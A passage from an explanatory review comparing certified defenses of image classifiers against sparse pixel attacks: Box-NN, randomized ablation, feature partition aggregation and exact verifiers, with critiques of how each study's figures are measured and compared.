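which Pal and colleagues call a conical approximation. It is zero inside the interval and grows steadily outside it, so the program can tell that moving an endpoint towards the pixel value would help. Added over all pixels, it gives the ℓ1 distance to the box, which is the total amount by which the pixel values fall outside. The limit of 50 therefore applies to a difference in total brightness, not to a number of pixels.

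Finally, misclassified images should affect the boxes too. If they scored zero, the program could learn nothing from them, so they enter the score with a minus sign. A confident mistake then costs more than a narrow one. Writing d̃₁ and d̃₂ for the two distances after these substitutions, the program maximizes the average over the training images of

s · min(d̃₂ − d̃₁, 50), where s is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

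The preprint's training formulas give the difference as d₁ − d₂, which must be a slip, because maximizing it would shrink the margins of correctly classified images.

With more than two classes, the minus sign means that raising the score of a misclassified image could replace one wrong label with another. This is because d̃₂ belongs to the nearest label other than the predicted one, and that label may also be wrong. Voráček and Hein had already trained point prototypes with a capped certificate and a sign for misclassified images. They avoid this problem by always comparing the correct label with all the others.

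After training, the program must compute predictions and certificates from the exact distances, because the substitute distances used in training can rank the boxes differently. Suppose an image lies outside a "3" box by 0.01 in each of ten pixels, and outside an "8" box by 0.9 in each of five. The substitute distances are 0.1 and 4.5, which favour "3". The exact distances are 10 and 5, so Box-NN predicts "8".

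In describing their training procedure, Pal and colleagues do not report the number of boxes, the value of τ or the training time. For comparison, Voráček and Hein used 4,000 prototypes for MNIST, trained them in a few hours on a laptop and published their code.

### More complex images

Pal and colleagues successfully trained Box-NN on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. They say the main limitation of their work is that axis-aligned regions are hard to learn efficiently, especially on more complicated datasets. They think the geometry that robustness requires stays the same on those datasets, and that the difficulty comes mostly from requiring the boxes to be strictly axis-aligned. They hope to use regions with richer shapes, even if calculating distances to them is slower.

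The optimization may be only part of the problem. MNIST digits are centered on a black background, so a box with a narrow interval for each pixel can cover many images of the same digit. A cat in a photograph may be anywhere in the frame, in any light, and moving it slightly changes most of the pixel values. A box that covers many cat photographs would need wide intervals for nearly every pixel, so it would also contain many images of other things. Narrow boxes would avoid including those images, but each would cover few cat photographs, so the classifier would need very many of them.

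Prototype classifiers that compare pixels have the same problem. The Euclidean one by Saralajew and colleagues classifies only 48.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Voráček and Hein reached 80.3% by comparing neural network features instead of pixels, and certified 40.5% of the images against changes of a given size in those features. But this certificate does not cover changes to the pixels. When they attacked the classifier by changing each colour value by at most 8/255, its accuracy fell to zero.

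Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, give a condition under which a certificate for features implies one for pixels. If the network enlarges distances near the image by at most a factor of L, a guarantee of size ε for the features becomes a guarantee of size ε/L for the image. Their training encourages this property but does not prove it holds, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical. For sparse attacks, L would have to limit how many features can change when one pixel does. In a typical deep network, a single pixel can influence nearly all later features, so a box classifier that counted changed features might be unable to certify even one changed pixel.

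## Comparing Box-NN with ablation, partition voting and exact verification

When Pal and colleagues tested Box-NN in 2024, the main competing methods all relied on voting. These methods label many partial views of an image with a neural network and return the most common label. A changed pixel can affect only the views that contain it, so a few changed pixels cannot overturn a large enough lead.

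### Voting on mostly hidden images

Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced randomized ablation in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. The method adapts Gaussian smoothing to sparse attacks. It makes copies of the image that each keep k randomly chosen pixels, and a network trained on such copies labels each one.

Levine and Feizi store each grey level s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no grey level produces, so the network can distinguish hidden pixels from visible ones. Painting hidden pixels black would make them indistinguishable from pixels that are black in the image. A method that Lee and colleagues developed at the same time replaces pixels with random values instead, without marking which ones are genuine. Its median certified radius on MNIST was 4, against 8 for ablation.

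The certificate comes from counting. Suppose an attacker changes ρ of the n pixels. A copy that keeps none of those pixels looks the same before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. The share of copies that keep at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(n − ρ, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from n. No label can gain or lose more than this share of the votes. With 45 of 784 pixels kept and eight changed, Δ is 37.8%. A label with more than 87.8% of the votes before the attack therefore keeps more than half of them afterwards, and nothing can overtake it.

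In practice, the program estimates the winner's share from 10,000 of the more than 10⁷³ possible copies.

The formula also limits how many changed pixels the method can certify. With 45 pixels kept, Δ passes 50% at twelve changed pixels, so even a unanimous vote can certify only eleven. Keeping 25 pixels raises the limit to 21, but the network then sees less of the image. In Levine and Feizi's tests on MNIST, going from 45 to 25 pixels lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.7% to 93.1% and the median certified radius from 8 to 5.

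The count assumes that the attacker wins every vote within reach, which real attacks may not do. When Levine and Feizi ran an attack on 275 digits, it had to change a median of 31 pixels before their classifier made a mistake or abstained, compared with 9 for an unprotected network.

### A better count of the same votes

Requiring a majority is stricter than necessary when the losing votes are spread over several labels. Suppose "3" has 75% of the votes and "8" comes second with 5%. In the worst case, "3" loses Δ and "8" gains Δ, so "3" stays ahead as long as Δ is below 35%. With 45 pixels kept, this condition certifies seven changed pixels, while the majority rule certifies four.

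Levine and Feizi had proved this rule too, but they did not use it in their experiments. It requires bounds on the shares of all the labels at once, which they warned could increase the estimation error. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a method that estimates all the shares together. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it raised certified accuracy at five pixels from 61.0% to 63.6%.

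Jia and colleagues also proved that a larger certificate would require knowing more about the network than its vote shares. They divide the partly hidden copies into those that can come only from the original image, only from the attacked image, or from both. They then use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about telling two distributions apart, to find the worst network consistent with the observed votes. In that network, every copy that can come only from the original image votes for the winner, and every copy that can come only from the attacked image votes for the runner-up.

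The tighter certificate seems to come mostly from the better estimates, though Pal and colleagues credit this analysis. For a single predicted label, the analysis changes the rule only by rounding each share to a whole number of copies. With more than 10⁷³ copies, this rounding makes almost no difference. Jia and colleagues themselves found the effect negligible on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### One pixel, one vote

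In *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024) removed the randomness. Their method, feature partition aggregation (FPA), divides the pixels into T groups and trains one network on each. Every pixel belongs to a single group, so changing it can alter only one vote.

For images, the best simple division gives each network every T-th pixel, a thin sample of the whole picture. With 25 networks, each sees 31 or 32 of the 784 pixels in a digit. If 20 networks vote for "3" and four for "8", the lead is 16 votes. Each changed pixel can turn at most one vote from "3" to "8", which reduces the lead by two, so eight changed pixels can at most produce a tie. FPA breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered label, here "3", so the certificate covers eight pixels. It holds with certainty because the program counts every vote. Here too the certificate has a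 ceiling, which is 12 pixels for 25 networks.

A variant of FPA adds a run-off between the two labels with the most votes. Every network, including those that first voted for a different label, votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. To change the result, an attacker must either push the winner out of the top two or make it lose to another label in the second round.

FPA also certifies predictions much faster than ablation. On MNIST, Hammoudeh and Lowd's FPA took an average of 2.9 milliseconds per prediction, while Jia and colleagues' version of ablation took 680 milliseconds. However, FPA took about ten times as long to train because it used 60 networks.

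Partition voting's guarantee also covers changes to the training data, which ablation and Box-NN do not protect against. If the certificate covers twelve pixels, the prediction holds even when an attacker picks any twelve positions and changes them in every training image as well as in the test image. Only the networks that use those positions can change their votes. The main version of this guarantee assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels.

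### The results of 2024

Pal and colleagues compared the median certified radii of these methods, using the best setting for each competing method. The last column below adds ordinary accuracy on MNIST at settings that reach the same medians. These figures come from the longer preprint version of the FPA paper (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023).

| Method | Median radius, MNIST | Median radius, Fashion-MNIST | Guarantee | Ordinary accuracy, MNIST |
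|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-NN | 13 | 22 | certain | not reported |
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 16 | 95% confidence | 96.9% |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 10 | not tested | 95% confidence | 93.1% |
| FPA, simple vote | 9 | not tested | certain | 95.8% |
| FPA, run-off | 12 | not tested | certain | 87.2% |

Box-NN has the largest median on both datasets, but it leads FPA with a run-off by only one pixel. If the experiments used the certified-accuracy formula as Pal and colleagues printed it, Box-NN's correct median could be 12, which would tie the two methods.

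Box-NN's curve of certified accuracy lies above those of the other methods except at small radii, where the other methods certify more images. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that Box-NN loses some accuracy on unaltered images, but they don't give the figure. The loss could matter a great deal to a user who expects few attacks. FPA with five networks classifies 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly, although its median certified radius is only 2.

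Choosing k or T in the voting methods involves the same trade-off, as Hammoudeh and Lowd's MNIST results for the simple vote show. With 25 networks, certified accuracy is 94.1% at one pixel and 20.1% at twelve. With 80 networks, it starts at 68.0% but is still 25.5% at sixteen pixels, where 25 networks can certify nothing.

### How fair the comparison is

Box-NN's certificates are deterministic, which is an advantage over ablation, but the difference in confidence does not explain the difference in medians. Hammoudeh and Lowd ran both versions of ablation at 99.99% confidence and obtained the same medians of 8 and 10. Box-NN does not have this advantage over FPA, which is also deterministic.

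Pal and colleagues copied FPA's results from the longer preprint instead of running FPA. They said they knew of no public implementation, although the 2024 conference version links to one. The table they used gives certified accuracy at only eleven radii for each setting, so the FPA curves are coarser than the others. However, the medians of 9 and 12 also appear in the conference paper.

On Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN is compared only with the original form of ablation. On MNIST, the improved form gained two pixels and FPA with a run-off gained four. Similar gains on Fashion-MNIST would still leave Box-NN ahead, but the gains might not be similar.

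A larger gap in the evidence is that there are no Box-NN results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. FPA reached a median of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 with 62.4% ordinary accuracy. Ablation reached a median of 16 on a sample of 400 ImageNet photographs with 61.0% accuracy, compared with about 76% for the same type of network without protection. Both methods can use whatever network works best on the data, provided it is retrained on partial images, whereas Box-NN must classify images using only intervals of pixel values.

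Where Box-NN works, its simplicity is an advantage. It is a single model that needs no neural network, random samples or ensemble. Pal and colleagues report no dedicated tuning for it, while each rival's median is the best over a range of settings. Its certificates also have no ceiling like those that k and T impose, so the same set of boxes can give small certificates to difficult images and very large ones to easy images. Matching or beating ensembles of neural networks at the median is remarkable for such a basic classifier, even on data as simple as MNIST. The result supports Pal and colleagues' argument that a defense should use the geometry of the data, although it does not isolate the geometry as the cause.

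The 2025 and 2026 papers on exact verification discussed next compare their methods with other verifiers, not with Box-NN, so they do not settle the ranking.

### Exact verification of ordinary networks

Box-NN, ablation and FPA all replace the usual classifier with one that is easier to certify. An exact verifier instead analyzes an ordinary network, checking one image at a time whether any permitted change alters the label. With enough time, it finds either a proof that no such change exists or a successful attack.

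A verifier called CoVerD avoids checking every set of five pixels separately by checking larger sets of up to 200 pixels, chosen so that any five pixels lie together in at least one of them. If no change to the pixels in a large set alters the predicted label, no change to any five of them does either. When CoVerD cannot prove this for a large set, it breaks the set into smaller ones. It passes the hardest cases to a slow but exact optimization program.

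Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, made these proofs succeed more often. CoVerD allowed all the pixels in a large set to change at once, although the attacker may change only a few. In a small example, changes to three inputs can lower a neuron's value by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Changing all three can lower it by up to 15.95, but an attacker limited to two can lower it by at most 14.55, the sum of the two largest decreases. The tighter limit can be enough to complete a proof, and the difference is greater when the set contains 200 pixels.

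This calculation gives the exact range of a linear function over the convex hull of the permitted images, the smallest convex shape containing them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the hull is the overlap between the box of allowed pixel values and a stretched ℓ1 ball. In high dimensions the stretched ball has almost the same volume as the hull, but it gives much looser limits. In their tests on attacks of more than four pixels, it did worse than the box, which has a far larger volume. Volume is a poor guide to robustness here, as it is with the localization of image classes.

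On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the new calculation made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast. Verification was still slow, with a limit of five hours per image on eight graphics processors.

FocusBranch, by Deng and colleagues, can also start from a single pixel. It tries to prove that no five-pixel attack involving that pixel can succeed. If the proof works, it can discard all those attacks together. If not, it tries again with attacks that involve a second pixel as well. Before starting, it tests a sample of cases to estimate whether this approach or the large sets will be quicker.

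For five-pixel perturbations, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate instances (each an image paired with a network) on fully connected networks, taking 75 seconds on average. The improved CoVerD of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen verified 42.5% of the same instances. On convolutional networks, which are more common for images, FocusBranch verified 85.9% and the improved CoVerD verified 61.4%.

Deng and colleagues took six fully connected networks and 100 MNIST digits for each, giving 600 pairs. Before running FocusBranch, they removed every pair for which they already knew a successful attack. FocusBranch verified 367 of the remaining 421 pairs, or 87.2%. That figure is not a certified accuracy because it excludes the removed pairs, and the 367 verified pairs are only 61% of the original 600. The 75-second average also excludes failed attempts, which could run for up to half an hour on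 a machine with four powerful graphics processors.

Over all 100 images, the rough median certified radius is 5 for five of the fully connected networks, 4 for the sixth, and 4 for two convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST. Box-NN's medians of 13 and 22 are far higher, but the verifier could not change the networks it was given. More verification time might raise some of these medians, but not all. For one of the MNIST networks, known attacks on six pixels or fewer broke 54 of the 100 images, so no verifier could give it a median of 6 on those images.

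The networks may well be more accurate than Box-NN on unaltered images, since each of the six classified at least 99 of its 100 digits correctly. An exact verifier is therefore the natural choice for someone who already has a network and wants to check particular predictions, while Box-NN suits someone who can choose the classifier and needs certificates quickly.

### What a pixel count leaves out

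All these methods measure an attack by the number of pixels it changes, regardless of where they are. A sticker on a road sign changes neighbouring pixels, and a defense can exploit that. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests on CIFAR-10, FPA certified 41.6% of images against any change to 24 pixels. A defense built for attacks confined to one patch certified 72.7% against the most favourable shape of 24-pixel rectangle, but none against the least favourable.

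A pixel count also doesn't measure how a change affects what the picture shows, so a larger certificate is not always better. Adding a short bar to the top of a "1" may turn it into a "7" while altering only a dozen pixels. A certificate for thirteen pixels would then require the classifier to keep labeling the image "1", which is now wrong.

The 2025 CVPR paper by Muthukumar, Pal, Sulam and Vidal addresses this problem by measuring the direction of a change as well as its size. For each image, it uses training images to estimate unsafe directions, along which a large enough change would alter the true label. A change counts as a serious threat only if it moves the image far in such a direction. Blur or compression can then count as a small change even when it affects every pixel. Unlike a pixel count, which needs no model of what the image means, this measure depends on how well the training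 images reveal the unsafe directions.

These methods also illustrate the lack of clear criteria that Cullen and colleagues criticize. A user would have to weigh one extra pixel of median radius against unknown ordinary accuracy, or against protection for the training data, and the median radius measures neither.

Their 2025 position paper also points out that certification does not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. Take a digit "3" that lies 3 pixels from its nearest box and 12 from the nearest "8" box. Box-NN certifies it against changes to four pixels. An attacker who changes twelve can move it into the "8" box, where it may lie as many as 15 pixels from the nearest box with any other label. Box-NN would then label it "8" and certify it against changes to seven pixels. The user, who sees only the altered image, would get a wrong label with a larger certificate than the original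 image had.
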